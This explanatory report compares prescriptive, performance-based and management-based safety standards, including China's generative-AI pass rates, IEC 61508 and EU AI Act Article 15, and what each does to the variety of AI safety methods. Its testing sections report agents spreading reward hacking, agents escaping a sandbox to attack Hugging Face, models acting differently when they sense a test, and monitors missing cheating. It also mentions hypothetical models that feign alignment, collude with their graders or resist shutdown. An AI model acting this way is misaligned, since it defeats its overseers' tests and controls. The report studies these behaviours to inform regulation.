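# Performance-based and prescriptive AI safety standards, and what they do to the variety of safety methods

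## Kinds of safety standard, and what variety of methods means

A safety standard is a written requirement meant to keep a product or an activity from hurting people. Some standards are laws. Others come from standards bodies or trade associations and bind nobody until a law, a regulator or a customer refers to them. Governments have written safety rules for factories, drugs and aircraft for generations, and in the last few years they and the standards bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). In all these fields, the people drafting the rules can name the technique that a company must use, or they can name the result that it must reach and let it choose the technique. Their choice affects cost, enforcement and how many different techniques an industry ends up using.

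### One hazard, four kinds of rule

Offshore oil platforms discharge water containing some oil, and occasionally they spill much more. An agency that wants less oil in the sea can require every platform to install a particular technology for separating oil from water. It can instead cap the concentration of oil in the discharge and let operators decide how to meet the cap. It can also require each operator to run a safety programme that includes analysing the risks, writing a plan, training staff, auditing the results and revising the plan. Or the law can make operators pay for any spill and leave prevention entirely to them.

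A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and engineering, classified rules like these in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Its second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, classifies rules by whether they require an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they target one contributor to the problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Combining these two distinctions gives four types of rule.

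| | Commands an action | Commands a result |
|---|---|---|
| **One contributor to the problem** | Prescriptive: install this separator | Performance-based: keep oil in the discharge below a set concentration |
| **The whole problem** | Management-based: analyse the platform's risks, write a plan, carry it out, revise it | General duty or liability: prevent spills, and pay for any that happen |

A prescriptive standard specifies the technique, design or test. A performance-based standard, which some writers call outcome-based, specifies the result and leaves the method open. A management-based standard requires an organisation to plan, carry out and document its own risk management. A general duty is a broad obligation, such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards, with no set threshold or method.

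Professionals often call management-based rules "performance-based", because both kinds of rule leave the choice of technology to the company. The National Academies committee objected that management rules set no limit on risk and prescribe how a firm must manage itself. The confusion matters for AI because several prominent AI standards are management standards. The difference between prescriptive and performance standards is also one of degree. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, give the example of plants beside a railway. A rule that the plants must not become a fire hazard or block the view leaves much more to judgement than a rule that they must stay at least three feet from the track, yet both are performance standards.

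Each type has its own weakness. An inspector can check a prescribed separator at a glance, but operators must keep using it after somebody invents a better one. A concentration limit lets them switch to the better one, provided that somebody can measure the oil reliably. Management rules suit hazards that are hard to measure, but the regulator needs staff who can tell a good plan from a merely complete one. Liability targets the outcome directly, but a company may believe that the accident will never happen, or know that bankruptcy limits what it will pay. The National Academies committee thought that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic. According to the National Academies' summary of the study, the committee also warned against choosing a design from generic lists of pros and cons like this one. Real regimes mix the types,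 and the National Academies found that management rules tend to operate alongside narrower ones.

### Why regulators moved towards outcomes

British workplace law before 1974 was mostly prescriptive, and lawmakers had built it up in response to one disaster after another. By 1970 about 1,000 people were still dying at work each year. The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, and its report became the landmark in the shift from prescriptive to outcome-based rules.

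Robens and colleagues (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments. Some were obsolete, such as a set of regulations from 1921 for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. A new regulation under the main factory and office laws took an average of five years from first draft to enactment, and one took fifteen. The rules also did not cover most of what went wrong. When factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966, they recorded 270 reportable accidents and could attribute only 50 to a clear breach of a regulation.

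The committee proposed a general duty on every employer to provide a safe system of work. Under this duty, regulations would state objectives wherever practicable, and separate codes of practice, which are quicker to revise, would describe methods. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 on this plan, and the Act is still in force. However, the general duties bind employers only "so far as is reasonably practicable", as Ashton (2022) recounts in *Reflections on Robens*.

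Some of the Robens committee's own evidence supported detailed regulation. Britain brought in detailed regulations in 1965 for power presses, where accidents often ended in amputation, and reported accidents fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee granted that nobody could prove the regulations caused the fall, but it accepted the figures as strong evidence that a statutory rule can work. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) reviews the arguments of later critics, who thought the committee naive about self-regulation and particularly doubted its assumption that employers and workers naturally share an interest in preventing accidents. Some of them regard its report as a blueprint for the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s.

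Robens's argument about obsolescence applies to AI more easily than the argument for self-regulation. AI techniques change faster than industrial machinery did, and in October 2024 Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, urged ministers to regulate outcomes where possible because technology-specific rules can quickly become outdated. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) cites this advice as part of a wider turn in AI policy towards growth. Self-regulation is harder to rely on for AI because a developer that neglects safety may harm people who have no dealings with it.

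### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A law that states only an objective leaves companies unsure what will satisfy the inspector. Regulators often respond with a safe harbour, a listed way of complying that they accept without further proof. In an early British example, the law on factory emissions required "the best practicable means" of preventing offensive smoke and gases, and a factory that met the chief inspector's published standards was presumed to comply. The law can also make a standard compulsory. Under regulations of 1967, a tractor safety cab complied only if it could satisfy the relevant British Standard, which had previously been voluntary.

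The European Union's form of safe harbour is the presumption of conformity. The legislature states a requirement in broad terms, and a European standards body then drafts a detailed "harmonised" standard at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a company that prefers another method has to assemble its own proof that it meets the requirement, which takes time and money.

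For this reason, a performance-based law can rest on a code that works like a prescription. Coglianese and colleagues report that codes of practice, written to help firms that cannot work out compliance for themselves, sometimes become the prescriptive standards that the law was supposed to replace. Detail can still become outdated after it moves into a code. A later review of British safety law, the UK government's *Reclaiming health*, praised the approved codes as practical examples, especially for smaller businesses, but found some of them out of date. A standard's effect on the choice of methods therefore depends on the safe harbour as well as the law itself.

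### The methods in question

In AI, a safety method is whatever a developer does to stop a system causing harm. The general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that training on large amounts of text has adjusted, and no engineer can simply read off from those numbers what a model will do. Developers therefore shape and check behaviour indirectly. The main families of method, most of which Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe, are these:

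- Training on feedback: people or another AI model judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. With human judges the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
- Training on written principles: the developer writes a set of rules, often called a constitution, and an AI model grades answers against it, so this family overlaps with AI feedback.
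- Filters and monitors: separate software around the model inspects requests, answers or actions, and blocks or reports the dangerous ones.
- Interpretability: researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and sometimes alter those patterns to change what the model does.
- Designs that aim at provable guarantees: researchers try to build systems whose safety follows from how they are constructed. One proposal in this spirit, Scientist AI, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

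### What counts as variety, and whether it is worth having

Methodological diversity depends on how many safety methods developers rely on, how evenly they use them, and how differently the methods fail. If nine in ten developers use RLHF and the rest use one other method, the industry has two methods but little diversity. An even split between human feedback and AI feedback may be little better, because the two methods could fail in similar ways.

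Dung and Mai give a reason to distrust a simple count of safety methods, because they argue that different methods can fail under the same conditions. They took seven safety techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. The conditions included a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour, and tasks for which judging an answer is no easier than producing it. In their judgement, human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven. AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between the model and its AI grader. Representation engineering, an interpretability technique, is vulnerable to only two, both of which also affect human feedback. They based these judgements on argument rather than measurement, and call them exploratory.

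Counting developers can also overstate how varied a group of models is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found language models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that models built separately may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

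The argument for variety is that developers who use the same method share its flaws. Dung and Mai calculate the effect for a single system with ten safeguards, each of which has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

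Variety has a different effect across an industry than within a single system. Suppose that ten developers each rely on one method, and that any method has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw. If all ten use the same method, there is a 10% chance that they all fail and a 90% chance that none does. If they use ten unrelated methods, they will almost never all fail, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The expected number of failures is one in both cases. Variety between developers therefore makes it less likely that all fail at once, which is valuable when customers can switch to a sound system or when one developer's trouble warns the rest. But if a single failure is enough to cause a very large harm, variety between developers increases the risk, unless each developer also layers different methods within its own system.

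Variety also provides a reserve of methods. Dung and Mai point out that if models began to resist being shut down, having another way of training them ready would be a great advantage. A developer looking only at its own product has little reason to keep such a reserve. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised a similar gap between private and common interest for decisions such as hiring. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm that adopts it but, because of correlated errors, leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

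The argument against valuing variety is that some methods are better than others, and everyone should copy the better ones. Nobody would have wanted a variety of power-press guards if some of them failed to keep hands out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the common objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind and conclude that some fail and the others are not decisive. They write about hiring, lending and criminal justice, so their conclusion applies to safety methods only by analogy, but it does suggest that anyone who wants variety for its own sake has to justify it. Unusual methods can also be expensive or reduce performance. In Dung and Mai's comparison, this tends to be most true of the techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, such as Scientist AI, while the inexpensive techniques that fit today's training process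 fail in nearly the same ways.

Developers therefore have an incentive to converge on cheap methods even before any regulation. RLHF became a default ingredient largely because it costs little and makes a model more useful to customers. Depending on its wording, a standard can strengthen that incentive, leave it unchanged or counteract it. This applies to laws, companies' own safety frameworks and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code). Anyone drafting or judging a standard needs to know whether it will push all developers towards the same safety methods, and whether those methods are good enough to justify this.

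## Reading a clause to see what it fixes

One standard usually mixes several kinds of rule, so its title is a poor guide to how much freedom it leaves. China's national standard for generative AI fixes a result by setting a minimum pass rate for a model's answers. It also fixes a technique, by requiring providers to screen what users type with keywords and similar tools, and a process, by requiring them to write rules for handling complaints. To predict how a standard will affect the choice of safety methods, a reader has to go through it clause by clause, and can ask the same five questions about each one.

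1. What does the clause fix: a result, a technique, a test or a process? The verb often gives it away. "Achieve" usually introduces a result, "use" or "adopt" a technique, and "establish" or "document" a process.
2. Who sets the threshold? The standard may state a number, or it may leave the decision to a regulator, an assessor or the developer. A clause without a number still has a threshold, since somebody must eventually decide whether the system passes.
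3. Is a list of methods closed, or does it only give examples? "Shall include" closes a list. "Such as" and "may include" leave it open.
4. What evidence will the assessor accept? A clause can allow any method and still have only one recognised way of proving that the method worked.
5. What happens to a developer who deviates? It may fail outright, or it may have to give reasons or prove that its own method is as safe.

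The clause normally shows what it fixes and whether a list is closed. The answers to the other questions tend to be in a note, an annex, an assessor's handbook or the law that refers to the standard. In most standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a "normative" annex is binding while an "informative" one is only advisory. Drafters do not always keep to these conventions.

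### China's pass marks for generative AI

China's cybersecurity standards committee, SAC/TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in February 2024. It describes the safety assessment that companies submit when they file a public chatbot or similar service with the authorities. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, describes it as a supporting document for China's 2023 rules on generative AI. In 2025 the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard that draws on it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November that year.

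Both documents list the same 31 types of risk. Eight concern what the drafters call socialist core values, and range from inciting subversion to promoting violence. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The main figures are also the same in both:

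| What the provider builds or measures | Figure |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords |
| Question bank for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks |
| Bank of questions that the model should refuse | At least 500 questions |
| Bank of questions that the model should answer | At least 500 questions |
| Sampled training data that passes | At least 96% when people check it, 98% when software does |
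| Sampled answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |
| Refusals, on questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals, on questions that the model should answer | At most 5% |

The meaning of a 90% pass rate depends on the test, even though the provider seems free to reach that rate by any method. The provider writes its own bank of questions, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, puts them to the model and counts the answers that contain none of the 31 risks. People judge the answers in one round, and software that looks for keywords or classifies text judges them in another. The same model will therefore score higher if the provider writes easier questions.

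The rate is also an average, so it can hide serious weaknesses. Each risk in the core-values and discrimination groups needs at least 50 questions, which is 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed every question on three of those risks would lose only about 7.5 percentage points and could still pass. Other dangers do not count towards the score. SAC/TC260 told providers in 2024 to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test or pass mark for them, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

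It is harder to say how binding the figures are. In the 2024 document, the pass rates and the size of the bank of questions that the model should refuse are requirements. The document uses "should" for the sizes of the keyword library and the other two question banks. Failing a "should" provision does not affect the overall verdict, so a provider with 8,000 keywords could apparently still meet the requirements in full. But the assessment chapter also requires the keyword library to comply with the chapter that sets the sizes, and a strict assessor could use that to treat the 10,000 figure as mandatory.

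The 2025 standard states the 90% figure in a binding clause and moves the test, the bank sizes and the refusal rates to an appendix marked "for reference". Yet the appendix uses "shall" for most of the sizes, and each test ends in a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. The standard as a whole is formally voluntary, and Tech Jacks Solutions lists it among China's recommended standards. But one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration, so a provider that needs the authorities to accept its filing has little reason to invent another test.

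The documents differ most in how they treat deviations. SAC/TC260 had an equivalence route, which the 2025 standard lacks. This route let a provider use a different technical or management measure if it explained the measure in detail and proved that it had the same safety effect. The assessment still had to record "does not conform" for that provision, with the explanation attached, and one such result on a binding provision lowered the overall conclusion from "fully met" to "partially met".

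### Graded techniques in IEC 61508

Chemical plants and factory machines rely on electronic safety systems, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the basic international standard for these systems, IEC 61508. It uses four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with higher levels for systems that have to remove more risk. Much of Part 3, which covers software, consists of tables that rate programming and testing techniques for each level. IEC (1997) defined the ratings as "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", with a dash meaning no recommendation for or against.

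In the table on software architecture, the row for using artificial intelligence to correct faults has a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition kept these ratings, according to *AI at work* (2021) for SIL 1 and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) for the other levels. The 2022 work explains that AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, simple, predictable and testable.

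These tables fix techniques loosely. The developer's analysis of the hazard determines the integrity level, which determines the ratings. A developer who wants to leave out a highly recommended technique, or to use one rated "not recommended", should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. For some purposes, the developer needs only one of several alternatives. The tables list eight for coping with faults while the software runs, including writing several different versions of the same program. The lists are also open, and a note to the table on modelling states that readers must not assume an unlisted technique is excluded.

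*CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's handbook for assessors, applies the same reading to audits. For each requirement, it separates what the developer must achieve from guidance on how. The developer can use the techniques in the guidance or others that meet the spirit of the standard, and the assessor must check that any substitute suits the requirement and the integrity level.

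Higher levels require more rigorous evidence. The handbook quotes a scale of rigour from the 2010 edition that runs from tests relying on judgement, through tests with objective acceptance criteria, to systematic reasoning such as formal proof. Judgement is enough at SIL 1 and 2. SIL 3 calls for objective criteria where they are available, and SIL 4 for the highest rigour available. A developer who wanted to use a neural network to correct faults in a SIL 3 system would probably find this requirement harder to meet than the "not recommended" rating, which only obliges them to justify their choice.

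IEC warned in a note that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, and told assessors to consider whether the developers fully understood the methods they had chosen. A developer can therefore follow every recommendation and still fail, so the tables offer less protection than a safe harbour would.

A draft third edition of Part 3, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the main technique tables in a normative annex, but the drafters have changed how the standard treats AI. They sort AI software into three technology classes. A draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment applies the standard directly to class I. For class II, developers would also have to meet requirements in a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

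### An "appropriate level" in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their life. The article gives no number for that level. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. The article therefore fixes a result, but so generally that it works much like a general duty, with a precise duty of disclosure added. The provider first decides what level is appropriate, and a regulator may later disagree.

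A few words determine how strictly each list in Article 15 binds a provider. Robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which "may include" backup plans, so a provider can make its system robust in some other way. The cybersecurity list is stricter. A provider's solutions "shall include, where appropriate" measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The provider must address these threats wherever they apply, but can choose the defences. A drafter can be quite specific about what a developer must guard against without choosing the method.

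The article gives almost no guidance on evidence. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The resulting standards will carry the presumption of conformity once the Commission cites them.

The work is running late. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate accuracy standard. By then the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products. It did so partly so that standards would be ready before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

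Article 15's effect on the choice of methods will depend heavily on the final form of these standards. An accuracy standard that accepted a single benchmark would give developers a strong reason to use whatever methods score well on it. The draft cybersecurity standard seems more open. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, it will provide objective criteria for judging whether a solution adequately meets a security goal, so developers could still choose the solution.

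### Two easy misreadings

A clause that sets a percentage can still limit the choice of method. Suppose two Chinese companies run chatbots whose users see equally safe answers. One trained its model to avoid harmful content. The other did less training and relies on a strong filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user. The Standardization Administration of China defines model-generated content as the model's own output before any further processing, and applies its 90% threshold to that output. The company with the filter could therefore fail, although its users are just as safe.

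The clause favours safety training over filtering answers, even though it names no technique. Another clause requires providers to screen what users type, so filters stay in use, but they cannot make up for a low score on the model's own output. A clause is narrower than it looks if a reader can think of a method that would protect people without improving the test result.

The opposite mistake is to treat advice or examples as binding. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) correctly reports that IEC 61508 rates AI as not recommended for correcting faults. It then concludes that systems that behave probabilistically or learn by reconfiguring themselves are "not allowed or strongly prohibited". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* makes a similar mistake when it cites this rating and then refers to "other" standards in which AI is "banned".

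Some readers also take the row to cover every use of AI. In Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a functional-safety engineer writes that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1, without mentioning that the row is restricted to fault correction. Yet the same post quotes another part of the standard, which says that AI can support supervision "in a very efficient way". ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, did not mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* took this as permission, while the engineer at Analog Devices thought that in theory the guidance in IEC 61508 would apply instead.

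These are the readings of researchers and engineers, and under the assessors' handbook, auditors should be more flexible. Still, an auditor can tick off a familiar technique much faster than judge a new one, especially with a checklist. The Chinese standard of 2025 gives two examples of making a model safer during training: optimising it against a bank of risky questions, and fine-tuning it on safety data. The assessment appendix repeats them after the words "such as", so the list is formally open. But the expected result includes training records that show safety optimisation, and a developer who made a model safe by means other than training would have no such records.

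People are already writing checklists of this kind for Article 15. *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the evidence of compliance into yes-or-no items and matters of judgement, such as whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use. The yes-or-no items include an alert system that warns people when performance drops, which the law itself does not mention. The institute's list has no legal force, but an auditor who adopted it would turn one sensible technique into a requirement. A developer can check whether a list is open to other methods by asking the auditor in advance how they would report on a company that used none of the listed methods but had good evidence for its own. If the answer is "non-compliant", the list is closed in practice.

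## Deciding whether a required outcome can be checked

A clause that specifies only the result gives developers the widest choice of method, but it protects nobody if no one can check whether they achieved it. Some results are easy to check, such as the concentration of oil in water. Others appear only years later, or so rarely that no affordable test would catch them. Many of the harms feared from AI are delayed or rare in this way, so a drafter has to work out what a test could show before writing a threshold into a standard.

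### A rule for choosing what to fix

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) proposes choosing a type of regulation based on two facts about an industry. The first is how cheaply the government can measure the harm that companies cause, either directly or through something closely correlated with it. The second is how alike the companies are. Coglianese and Lazer consider them alike if most run similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable.

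| | Companies alike, technology stable | Companies differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Fix either the result or the technique | Fix the result |
| **Result costly to measure** | Fix the technique | Regulate management |

The reasoning assumes that a company usually knows better than the government how to prevent harm, but has little motive to spend money on prevention or to share what it knows. If the government can measure the result, it can require that result and let companies use their knowledge to achieve it. If the companies are alike, it is worth the government's effort to look for one good technique, because that technique will suit nearly all of them for years. If neither condition holds, the government can still require each company to look for its own hazards and act on them.

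American meat inspection shows why a regulator might be in that last position. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and processing methods were changing quickly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to map its process, find the points where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each point and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and the techniques.

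A regulator can sometimes calculate a harm instead of measuring it directly. For example, it can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the station burns. Nobody has found an input to AI development that predicts a model's harms as reliably as fuel predicts emissions.

Coglianese and Lazer offer the rule as a general guide. They warn that management rules fail if companies leave the public's interest out of their plans or never carry the plans out. A Massachusetts law requires companies to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but does not require them to follow the plans.

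The rule is also based only on the costs of reaching a given goal, and variety is not a factor. An industry in which everyone already uses the same method looks like a good candidate for a required technique, but requiring it would keep the industry uniform. Someone who wants several methods in use therefore has an extra reason to require an outcome instead of a technique wherever the rule allows either.

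### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, meets only half of the likeness condition. Leading developers use similar methods, such as RLHF, at any one time, but they replace their models and techniques within months, so a rule that named a technique would soon be out of date.

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) concludes that governments should regulate AI mainly through management rules. It argues that a regulator can set one design or test for a whole class of products when the class is stable and causes known problems for reasons that people understand reasonably well. AI includes skin-cancer detectors, film recommendations and chatbots, which cause different harms through different faults in data, software or training, and developers keep changing them. A single design rule or performance test would therefore fit AI as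 a whole badly. The paper makes an exception for narrow uses, such as a car's braking system, which should pass the standard braking test whether or not it contains AI.

This is a good argument against a single test for AI as a whole, but a weaker one against a test for a single hazard. A model that explains how to make a chemical weapon poses much the same danger whoever built it and whatever else people use it for. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests of AI models, already scores 54 models on how well their safeguards resist people seeking that kind of help. A standard could set required results for a few such hazards and regulate how companies manage the rest.

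*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves, though a few could be specific from the start. Its examples of specific rules include following a set protocol to test for dangerous capabilities and training models with RLHF. In the meantime, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers interpret the principles, and governments would urgently build their own expertise.

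Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this plan and accept that anyone who rejects them may want more rules sooner. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can cope with uncertain requirements. They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's and that regulators lack expertise and information. But they assume regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

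Some of these assumptions make the plan risky. A developer that wants to spend less on safety will interpret a principle in its own favor, and a regulator without expertise will struggle to object. How well such a regime worked in its early years would depend heavily on how fast the government hired people who could challenge developers' interpretations.

Both proposals leave developers free to choose techniques at first. Coglianese and Crum want to preserve that freedom by requiring a process instead of a method. Schuett and colleagues expect more rules later, and the effect on variety will then depend on what those rules specify. A rule that made every developer use RLHF would reduce variety far more than a limit on how often a model gives dangerous help.

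The knowledge needed to set a limit of this kind has developed slowly for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game these tests.

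### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a standard allows an AI agent to take a destructive action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. A tester gives the agent *n* tasks and sees no destructive action. How large must *n* be before the tester can say the agent meets the standard?

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, the tester sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

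| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

China's standard for generative AI sets a minimum of 1,000 test questions. That is enough to check its 90% pass mark, since the sampling error at that level is about two percentage points either way. But even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service answering 100 million questions a day would give 300,000 bad answers.

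The developer also needs a system that fails much less often than the limit allows. An agent that fails right at the limit, once in 10,000 tasks, has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 tasks, a rate nearly 30 times lower than the limit. A drafter can reduce this margin by allowing a failure or two, but the test then needs more trials.

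Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because they commonly design critical flight systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practicable amount of testing could establish such a rate. Running several different versions of the program side by side does not solve the problem, because the calculation for the combined system assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would also take an impossible amount of testing.

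Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that someone who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence that the program will run for the next million. Evidence of careful development, or a good record with earlier products, can raise confidence somewhat, but they thought it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. People who approve such systems have to rely on other evidence as well, sometimes in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

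AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If a short question costs a cent to ask and grade, 3 million trials cost $30,000. If each trial is an agent's task that costs $10, they cost $30 million, and the developer would have to pay again for each new version. Instead of counting failures, some company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. For ordinary chatbots, developers can afford enough trials, but it is harder to establish whether the trials meet the formula's assumptions.

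### Why trials of AI show less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. This assumption fails when agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models, which recorded how often the agents cheated on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheat spread even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, with 34% of agents still cheating.

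Survey statisticians use a formula in which *n* trials, run in groups of *m* with a correlation of ρ between results within a group, count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent trials. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 trials count as about 2,750. If none of them failed, the results would support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 900, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the tester seemed to have shown.

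Keeping agents apart is hard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

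Isolated copies of a model are not fully independent either, because they share the same trained weights. If an unusual phrase triggers a flaw, the flaw may appear in every trial that contains the phrase and in no others. Testing a model on a thousand rewordings of one question may reveal little more than testing it on the original question.

The formula also applies only to the kind of task tested. People put general-purpose models to new uses after release, and some look for ways to make a model fail. Gray Swan pays members of the public to do this. In one competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. People made well over 1,000 attempts each on average, so almost everyone would have succeeded at least once if successes had been spread randomly across attempts, but only 1,179 people did. The average rate is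 therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found signs of such awareness in some of its own audits and warned that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Its researchers drew their main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention being tested, but conceded that this was far from enough, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Running more trials does not solve the problem, because even three million clean trials would show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

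Finally, somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually detect cheating through human inspection or an AI judge, both of which can be unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise presents its figures as what its tool detected and warns against taking them as absolute claims about a model.

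A drafter can allow for missed cases if someone has measured how often the judge misses them. A judge that catches 80% of failures raises the bound from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. False alarms cost money because people must examine each one before anyone can declare the test clean. If the judge wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000, a test of 30,000 runs produces about 30 false alarms.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concludes that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

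### What one current measure could support in law

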